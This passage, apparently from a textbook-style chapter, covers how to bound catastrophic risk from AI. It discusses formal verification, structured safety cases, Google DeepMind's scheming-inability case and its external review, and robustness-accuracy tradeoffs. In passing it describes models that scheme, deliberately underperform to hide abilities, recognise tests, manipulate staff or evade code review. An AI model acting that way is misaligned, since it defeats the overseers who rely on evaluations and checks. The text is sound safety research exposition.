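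Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. Their method certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier with the same computing budget. They also applied the method to a random sample of adversarial contexts, which are hostile instructions wrapped around the same request. For every task and model, at least 42% of the contexts in their distribution were risky, at 95% confidence. These bounds are sound for large networks, but each one covers a single prompt and a test that a computer can apply to the text of a reply.

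### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. For the same reason, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. For any program P, we can build a new one that runs P in isolation and then deletes a hospital's records. The new program does harm exactly when P finishes, so a checker that judged every program's harm correctly would also decide which programs finish.

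Despite this result, engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, or write programs in a restricted form, for instance with a fixed limit on every loop, so that a checker can always reach an answer. They can also build a checker that may answer "don't know". A guard could run only code that comes with a proof and block everything else, including some harmless programs.

A language model that writes at most a fixed number of tokens always finishes. For any test that also always finishes, a computer could in principle check every reply to every prompt of limited length, but this would take too much computation. The problem becomes undecidable again when the model writes programs and the test must determine whether they are secure, which is why Wadhwa and colleagues require a fixed test that a computer can always complete. Their bound therefore applies only to the test's result.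 If the test searches for an email address, a reply that spells the address out in words will pass.

### What has been verified, and by whom

The strongest results for complete working systems concern conventional software. In its HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA showed that verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann cites this as evidence that verified security is possible in principle, but notes that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with system size.

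Ammann's programme, which has £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to have AI agents do that work. A person would still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and a small, trusted checker would check the proofs. She expects specifications to include probability bounds, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

The original plan, from early 2024, was more ambitious. It aimed to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper". Nine teams were funded to work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

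ARIA then moved the £18 million for the programme's machine-learning phase into tools for modelling and proof. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Dalrymple, who was running the programme, said it would probably have selected no team for that phase, because he now expected many of the required capabilities to arrive without it. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains, though the first round continued.

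The money for applications now goes mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects that share £22 million. Their targets include code used on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The projects are meant to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The page reports progress on tools and on models of pharmaceutical supply chains, but no completed verified system.

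AI can already write software much faster than people can verify it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The test was about writing the code, and a working program can still contain security flaws that a proof would have exposed. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

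Critics of this approach accept that people can prove theorems about programs, but doubt that such theorems can protect anyone from an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control, since those disasters happen in the physical world. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, a developer would need a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, writing that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

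The critics also think a partial guarantee would offer little protection against an attacker. If a DNA machine wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous orders, each independently, someone who places 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Proving even a modest bound might also require a model of the world nearly as detailed as proving a strict one would.

Supporters respond that guaranteed safe AI has never required a failure rate of zero, though it is commonly misread that way. A specification may permit a small probability of harm, and some methods qualify even if they only converge on a bound at a known rate. Supporters also see value in an ambitious goal that shows how far current methods fall short. But this response doesn't resolve the objection about attackers, because the permitted probability would have to be extremely small to protect against them. A looser bound is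 more useful where nobody is searching for the failure and a backup can limit the damage, as when software balances supply and demand on a power grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI capable of seizing control is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too, because the AI would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably. But an attacker's model has to be good enough to find only one route to a disaster, while a model that supports a proof has to include every route. They are more convincing when they say that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written world model at least lets outsiders challenge those assumptions.

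Governments might also use proofs to check each other's AI systems without needing much trust, which Dalrymple and colleagues compare to verification under nuclear treaties. But Ammann points out that whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system actually in use. A computer can check the proof, but somebody may have to inspect a data centre to find out which program is running there.

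Both sides can support narrower goals. A developer might well prove that a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens. Proving that every sequence it accepts is harmless would require the biological knowledge that the critics say is missing.

### Reading a proof of safety

Suppose the developer tells a hospital, "We have proved that our agent cannot destroy patient records." An assessor should start with the specification, the exact property that was proved. If that property is only that the agent never issues a delete command, the agent could still overwrite every record with blanks, even though the proof is correct.

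The world model may omit a route to the same harm. For example, it might treat the agent's messages as text with no further effects, although a technician who is told to wipe a server may do it. It may also omit the physical properties of the hardware, which attackers have exploited to break into formally verified systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note these attacks and propose extending proofs down to the processors and sensors, and building hardware that reveals tampering.

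The developer may also hold a certificate that the agent's guard gives the same verdict when an attacker changes up to three words of a request. This certificate does not bound failures in use. If the guard gives the wrong verdict on the original request, the certificate guarantees only that the verdict will stay wrong after such changes. It also does not cover attackers who change a fourth word, or ordinary users, who will send requests that resemble none of the certified ones.

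The hospital might get more protection from a simpler claim, for example that the agent's computer has no connection to the offline backups. Engineers can check this by inspecting the cables and network settings, without modelling the agent's behaviour, though they would still have to consider what a technician might do if the agent asked.

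## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The hospital's engineers can confirm that the agent has no route to the offline backups, but the agent could still damage live records, medical devices or another organisation's systems. No single proof, test or guard covers all of these. To bound the total risk, a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence, and a safety case is the argument that connects them.

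### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the agent can't erase the hospital's backups". Evidence is something an assessor can examine, such as an engineer's record of the cables and network settings. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is that the agent can act only through its computer, which has no connection to the backups.

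Writing the argument down makes it easier to see how it could fail. For example, a technician might connect the backup drive because the agent asks for it. This possibility is a defeater, meaning that it would undermine the claim if true. The hospital could require two people to approve every connection, or narrow the claim to what the agent can do without human help. If it does neither, it should record the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it.

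Large safety cases link many claims in a tree. An author may divide a claim into narrower ones, but must then show that they leave nothing out. She may replace a claim about the deployed agent with one about the tested agent, but must then show that the two are alike in every way that matters. She may also replace a vague term such as "serious harm" with an exact definition.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest an order of work for AI developers:

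1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, the other software and the people involved.
2. List the specific outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the whole into smaller subsystems.
5. Assess what each subsystem could do alone.
6. Assess what the subsystems could do together.

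The last step matters for an agent that runs in thousands of copies, because copies that are harmless alone may cause harm when they cooperate. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment period. They treat probabilities for the individual claims as optional.

### Four kinds of argument

The claim at the top of the tree, that the system won't cause a catastrophe, needs an argument to support it. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds.

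An inability argument is the claim that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching. Testers list the ways a person or the system itself could cause one, then design simpler tasks that anyone following those strategies must be able to do. If the system fails the tasks even after training on them, it probably can't carry out the strategies. The argument fails if the testers overlook a strategy that somebody else finds, such as combining the system with other software.

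A control argument is that the system might be dangerous without safeguards, but the existing safeguards prevent it from doing harm. Testers assume that some users and models will try their best to cause a catastrophe, and check whether they could get past the safeguards.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as the developer intends. The developer has to show that this behaviour will continue under new conditions and on very rare inputs, and has to rule out the possibility that the model is behaving well only while it waits for a better opportunity. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably require fundamental research advances.

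A deference argument relies on AI advisers that judge another system to be safe. The developer needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers and evidence that their judgments are at least as reliable as human experts'.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as AI becomes more capable. They rated 16 example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could provide and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got top marks on all three.

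Most methods for bounding risk support one of these arguments. A guard or a disconnected computer supports a control argument, and a long record of clean tests on realistic tasks supports a trustworthiness argument. A developer can use both arguments and rely on the guard only when the agent misbehaves.

### Looking for defeaters and weighing evidence

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. An assessor checks whether the top claim would follow if all the evidence and justifications were sound, searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), and judges how much risk the unresolved doubts leave. A number for overall confidence means little while serious defeaters are unresolved.

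In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company. They looked for defeaters by brainstorming, by checking each step of the argument, and by comparing the case with other fields. British guidance on employees who betray their employers led them to notice that their case hadn't considered an agent that manipulates staff, or one that helps an outsider reach the company's data.

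They also worry that AI can now write a polished safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose testing the person who makes the decision, for instance by planting an error in the case to see whether she finds it. They have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on a decision-maker.

An assessor weighs a piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a safe agent would pass a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one would pass 50% of the time because it often recognises the test. A pass is then 1.9 times as likely from a safe agent, so an assessor who started at even odds should be 66% confident after a pass that the agent is safe. If a dangerous agent would pass only 1% of the time, she should be 99% confident.

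Passing a second test of the first kind would raise her confidence from 66% to 78% if the results were independent. But if a dangerous agent that recognises one test always recognises the other, the second pass leaves her confidence at 66%.

### Dividing a bound among claims

RobotCorp, a fictional company, makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. It wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Its top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

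Barrett and colleagues divide the limit between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't. They divide the second half between mistakes and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the company didn't intend).

| Source of harm | Limit over three months | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 | Nobody has derived the target |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
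| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Total for mistakes and scheming |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Divided by route, without agreed shares |
| Scheming through the robots' software | 1 in 40,000 | Most of the evidence still to be gathered |
| Scheming through the company's own systems | No number | "Acceptable residual risk" |

The limits for malice, mistakes and scheming add up correctly:

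1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

The sum is a valid bound on the total even if the harms are correlated, as long as every possible harm falls under one of the claims. Some harms have more than one cause, such as an employee and a scheming agent working together. Barrett and colleagues assign each of these to its dominant cause, but they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases.

The arithmetic fails at the next level down, where the claim about the robots' software assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to scheming. That leaves nothing for an agent that, for example, steals company money to pay for computing power. An equal split would give each of the two routes 1 in 80,000. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't set these shares.

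The safety case also has no numbers for the individual defences against harmful software. RobotCorp plans to check the agent's code before it enters the product, and to give the robots physical limits that work even if the code is bad. The case defines E as the proportion of deliberately harmful changes that the checks must stop, but doesn't give it a value.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is certain to attempt one harmful change in the three months, and that the physical limits fail to prevent unacceptable harm in 1 case in 100. To keep the risk at 1 in 40,000, the checks may miss at most 1 attempt in 400, so E has to be at least 99.75%. The company could support this at 95% confidence by planting about 1,200 harmful changes and catching them all. If the agent makes 20 attempts, the checks may miss only 1 in 8,000, and the company would have to plant and catch about 24,000 changes.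 In both cases, the planted changes have to be as hard to detect as the agent's own, and the physical limits must not be more likely to fail when the checks do.

The company also has to divide the doubt it allows among the limits for malice, mistakes and scheming. If it has 95% confidence in each limit, its confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. To be 95% confident in the total, it needs about 98.3% confidence in each.

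Barrett and colleagues took their argument further by assuming, as a Google DeepMind safety case had, that oversight works as well on an AI agent as on human employees. They withdrew the assumption because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could count as evidence against it. The target for E is better because a test could show that the checks fail to meet it.

The small team that produced the case listed 18 defeaters, most of them unresolved, and changed the decision that the case was meant to support. RobotCorp would now decide whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent. The team built the case in 12 weeks to try out a method, so it can't show whether a real company could reach 1 in 10,000. But it illustrates how a tidy division at the top of a case can hide claims lower down that nobody knows how to quantify.

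### Safeguards that fail together

Limits on separate sources of harm add up, while the failure rates of successive safeguards multiply if the failures are independent. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together once in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both. The shared cause occurs once in 10,000 attempts. The other failures, at 9 in 10,000 for each safeguard, are independent. The chance that both safeguards fail is therefore about

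0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.000101,

or roughly 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 10 in a million |
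| 10% | 101 in a million | 100 in a million |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third safeguard hardly helps if it shares the same weakness. If it instead fails independently of the others, also once in 1,000 attempts, it reduces the risk in the 10% row from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million.

RobotCorp's physical limits are a good example of a safeguard that doesn't depend on code review, because an agent that fools every code reviewer still can't make a motor exceed a limit set in hardware. A second reviewer who reads the same code with the same tools adds less. Barrett and colleagues ask for evidence that the checking tools don't all miss the same defects. They also want the company to discount any tool the agent helped to build, since the agent's work could cause several tools to miss the same defects.

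Testing can't easily establish that safeguards fail independently, as Butler and Finelli showed for redundant programs. At the rate in the 10% row, a company would need about 10,000 attempts to see one joint failure on average, and far more at the lower rates. It therefore has to rely partly on an argument about how the safeguards work.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A safety case can also contain an error that nobody has found. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The bound that the case supports applies only if the argument is sound, so the total risk is

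P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose a case concludes that the risk is one in a billion. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The total is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the risk stated in the case and, as with an overlooked flaw in the agent itself, nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

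A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk if the case is flawed isn't 100%. For this figure, an assessor can reasonably use the risk they would have assigned without the case, which makes the correction larger for more dangerous systems. If that risk were 10% instead of 1%, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, which would use up the whole yearly limit of the developer with a million daily tasks.

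The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is much harder to justify. Suppose reviewers had examined 20 comparable safety cases and found no serious errors. By the zero-failure formula, the rate of flawed cases could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 sound cases, and even then the reviewers might have missed some errors. With a 14% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if there is one, the total risk is about 1 in 700, however low the risk calculated in the case.

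A developer can reduce its dependence on one argument by making a second one that doesn't share its assumptions. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophic failure is 1% when both are flawed and one in a billion otherwise, the total risk falls to about one in 90 million. But arguments can share flaws. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, the total risk is about one in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same tests, or on the same list of threats, could easily share more of their flaws than that.

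### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first argue that to cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how its overseers work and using that knowledge. They then argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

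This structure offers some protection against mistakes, since the conclusion holds even if the model has one of the abilities. If the tests had a 5% chance of missing each ability and the errors were independent, they would miss both only 1 time in 400. But the two sets of tests use the same general method, and a model that deliberately underperforms could hide both abilities. If a tenth of the errors had a common cause, the chance of missing both would nearly triple, to about 1 in 140. These figures don't include the chance that the theory is wrong.

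*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined both halves. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review, with little help from Google DeepMind. They read the case separately before discussing it so that they wouldn't all settle on the same concerns.

The reviewers found that the case didn't define severe harm or specify who would use the model. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Search. To continue, the reviewers wrote their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

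The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the theory about harm. Phuong and colleagues had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth to cause harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

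Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold, but the CrowdStrike accident shows that a single bad change can pass a company's normal checks and cause severe harm. Neither company was sabotaged. However, a scheming model might make such a change deliberately, and it would need little stealth if everyone took the change for a mistake.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as that the model didn't reliably show great stealth on those tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use. They gave their verdicts in words rather than probabilities because probabilities would have been highly subjective and many results overlapped. The two who weighed the evidence valued the exercise but didn't find its output directly useful.

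They also credited Google DeepMind with an unusually explicit argument, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They held the argument to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether the company had used it to make one or meant it only as research. If it was research, the missing details about users and oversight are less serious, but the objection to the theory still stands.

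Barrett and colleagues later found that RobotCorp couldn't reuse the case. The case's threshold for harm, as the reviewers had defined it, was a hundred times RobotCorp's. The case also assumed Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model, so it was really a control argument. Suppliers of safety-critical parts in other industries state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both papers, so the RobotCorp exercise isn't an independent check on the review.

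### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, including a pilot report in 2025 and one on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls METR's reviews the closest related work, but says its own team had only limited contact with the developer. Anthropic rates risks in words, so an outsider can't add the ratings for different threats or apply Ord's correction to the total.

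OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

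The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. They don't cover its later use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the case, each with the power to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. Several vetoes are valuable if the managers notice different problems, but one omission in a document they all rely on can mislead them all.

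OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a new process the company had introduced, along with several layers of protection meant to reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. How far the layers lower the risk depends on how often one cause defeats several of them.

### What the critics object to

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues report Nancy Leveson's concern that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that assessors may not notice. They cite a similar criticism from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod crash. He wanted to turn safety cases into "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on how a system could fail.

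Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the safety case and having outside experts write a risk case against it, as if the system were on trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives the trial approach some support. The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, wrote three opposing cases, and found unresolved problems in the original case. The review doesn't show whether a company under pressure to release a model would change its plans in response.

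Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but leave out much of what those industries do. Aerospace engineers judge an engine's safety by the decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, as well as by its final tests. Most AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and include little about the choices that produced it. Feakins and colleagues fear that this will lead to "paper safety", where a company writes a document to approve what it has already decided to do.

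The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but a company that writes its safety case in the last weeks before launch will gain little from it.

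The complaint about focusing on deployment applies less to some proposals than to others. Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count design and training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this work discusses the earlier stages, though briefly. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment but say that others could adapt their framework to training decisions. OpenAI's guidelines now apply the idea to training itself.

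Separate cases for training and deployment would answer only part of the objection, because decisions at one stage can undermine the argument at another. For example, a developer might train a model in a way that makes its written reasoning harder to follow. The training may meet every requirement of its own case, but a later case that relies on people reading that reasoning would lose much of its evidence.

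## Whether a tighter bound must cost capability

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable, so that a later safety case can rely on it, may have to accept a less capable model. There is a simple mathematical answer to whether a bound can ever be tightened without losing capability, but it doesn't settle most real cases.

### The best design under a limit

Let each design d that the developer could build have a value V(d) and a yearly risk of catastrophe R(d). The best value available under a limit b is

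V*(b) = the highest V(d) among designs with R(d) ≤ b.

Every design that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. Tightening the limit can therefore rule out designs but never add any, so the highest achievable capability can only fall or stay the same.

Suppose the developer with a million daily tasks has four designs to choose from.

| Design | Value per year | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
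|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent | $100 million | 10 in 10,000 |
| Agent with a guard | $90 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Agent with a keyword filter | $80 million | 4 in 10,000 |
| Agent with no internet access | $60 million | 0.5 in 10,000 |

The guard is better than the keyword filter on both counts, so a developer that already uses the filter could halve its risk and gain $10 million a year by switching.

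The shadow price of a limit is the performance lost per unit of risk removed. If designs vary continuously, it is the slope of V*(b). Adding the guard to the unrestricted agent costs $10 million and lowers the risk by 8 in 10,000, or $1.25 million for each 1 in 10,000. Replacing the guarded agent with the offline one costs another $30 million and lowers the risk by only 1.5 in 10,000, or $20 million for each 1 in 10,000. The guard is therefore worth adding if a catastrophe would do more than $12.5 billion of damage, while going offline is worth it only if the damage would exceed $200 billion. The price often rises as the cheap precautions run out, and it does so for quantilizers too.

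The shadow price can also be zero. Tightening the limit from 20 to 10 in 10,000 does not reduce capability, because the developer would choose the unrestricted agent under either limit. The same is true of tightening it from 3 to 2 in 10,000, since the guarded agent is the best choice under both.

Suppose engineers invent a better guard, worth $95 million at a risk of 1 in 10,000, just as a regulator tightens the limit from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The developer's value rises from $90 million to $95 million under the stricter limit. This is consistent with the rule, which applies only to a fixed set of designs. Research changed the set, and the developer could have used the new guard under the old limit too. A strict limit may even be the reason somebody looked for the better guard.

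### Paying for missing evidence

The table lists true risks, which nobody knows. The developer has to choose using the upper bounds it can demonstrate, which may be much higher.

Suppose the limit is 2 in 10,000. The guarded agent meets it, but the developer's tests can only show that the agent's risk is at most 20 in 10,000. The developer can show that the offline agent's risk is at most 1 in 10,000, because engineers can check that it has no connection. The developer therefore has to release the offline agent and give up $30 million a year. If a longer test or a better argument lowers the guarded agent's bound to 2 in 10,000, the developer recovers that money without changing the system, so the evidence is worth up to $30 million a year. New evidence might instead show that the guarded agent is more dangerous than anyone thought.

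Choosing by demonstrable risk can also favour the more dangerous of two systems. Suppose a simple agent has a true risk of 1.5 in 10,000 and a demonstrated bound of 2 in 10,000, while a complex agent has a true risk of 0.1 and a bound of 50. The limit admits only the simple agent, which is 15 times as risky. A regulator may still have to accept that result, because it can't tell this complex agent from one whose true risk is 50.

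### Robustness against accuracy

Researchers have studied the conflict between safety and performance most closely in image classifiers. A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker makes a small change to each image. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers make similar changes to the training images and train the classifier to label the changed images correctly.

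Making a network more robust to attack can substantially reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports a network that scored 78.0% on ordinary images and 20.9% on attacked ones when trained on both kinds equally. When trained only on attacked images, it scored 62.3% and 39.2%. For this network and training method, each point of accuracy gained on attacked images therefore meant losing about 0.86 points on ordinary ones.

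Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some data, no method can avoid a conflict between robustness and accuracy. In their example, a classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each follow a bell curve whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 standard deviations, any one of them has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time, but their average does 99.9% of the time.

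An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, hardly changes. The proof then comes down to how the classifier handles conflicts between the two kinds of evidence:

1. In 5% of ordinary examples the strong feature is wrong, and the weak ones nearly always disagree with it.
2. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, because 0.05 × 0.2 already uses up its 1% of errors.
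3. In the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, the attacker creates a conflict that looks the same, so the classifier again sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time.
4. Its robust accuracy is then at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. It could do better on the other 5% only by answering against all its evidence, which would cost far more standard accuracy.

If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's standard error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ × p ÷ (1 − p). When p is 95%, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Raising standard accuracy to 99% lowers robust accuracy to at most 19%, a loss of at least 76 points. More training data would not help, because the tradeoff comes from the data distribution.

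Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images aren't like this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the closest training images from different categories were 0.212 apart, while attackers in experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. Three other collections were also well separated once the researchers removed a few duplicate or very noisy images.

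If all images from different categories are at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for any attack that moves an image by less than r. It assigns each image to the nearest category. An attacked image is still less than r from its own category and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. But building this classifier requires knowing every possible image in each category, and Yang and colleagues could measure distances only in samples. They attributed the much weaker robustness of real networks to training methods that generalise poorly, because their adversarially trained network resisted attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved several of their networks' accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images.

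Progress since then at least partly fits that explanation. The last row below comes from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a stronger attack than the 2020 experiments did.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2020 | 93.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2020 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| Another robust method with dropout, 2020 | 84.7% | 52.3% |
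| Top of the ranking, April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The top-ranked classifier is more accurate than both earlier robust ones on ordinary and adversarial images, and it nearly matches the ordinary network on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images, so it sacrifices less accuracy but takes more computing power. The best ordinary classifiers have also improved, to nearly 100% accuracy on ordinary images, so a gap of about six points remains.

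Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power developers add. They estimate that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels. That part of the shortfall from 100% comes from how researchers define the attack, since no classifier should be expected to call a picture a horse once the attacker has made it look like something else.

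Training methods also matter. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that weakening the training attacks on images the network could barely classify raised standard accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. They report that a method based on this finding improves on 14 earlier ones.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, asked how far robust training moves the boundary between two categories when the classifier can take any shape. For attacks of size ε, the boundary moves by at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. They describe the earlier conflict as one for linear classifiers, but the theorem that Tsipras and colleagues proved covers every classifier. Both results can hold because that theorem needs an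 attack as large as the gap between the two labels' averages, while the new estimate is useful mainly for small attacks. That estimate may also require up to about 1/ε³ᵈ examples when d numbers describe each input, which is 10³⁰ examples for ε = 0.1 and d = 10.

A guard for an AI agent may be closer to the example with the unavoidable conflict than to photographs. The command that deletes an unused folder can be identical to the one that deletes a hospital's emergency files, whereas a horse never looks like a truck. If the guard can't tell the two commands apart, it can miss fewer harmful commands only by blocking more harmless ones. Even for photographs, the best robust error rate is 26%, so these experiments provide little evidence about how much capability would be lost in going from one failure in a million to one in a billion.

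### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some recent theorems seem to show that safety and general intelligence are incompatible. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- Accuracy: the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- Trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
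- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has some chance of solving it.

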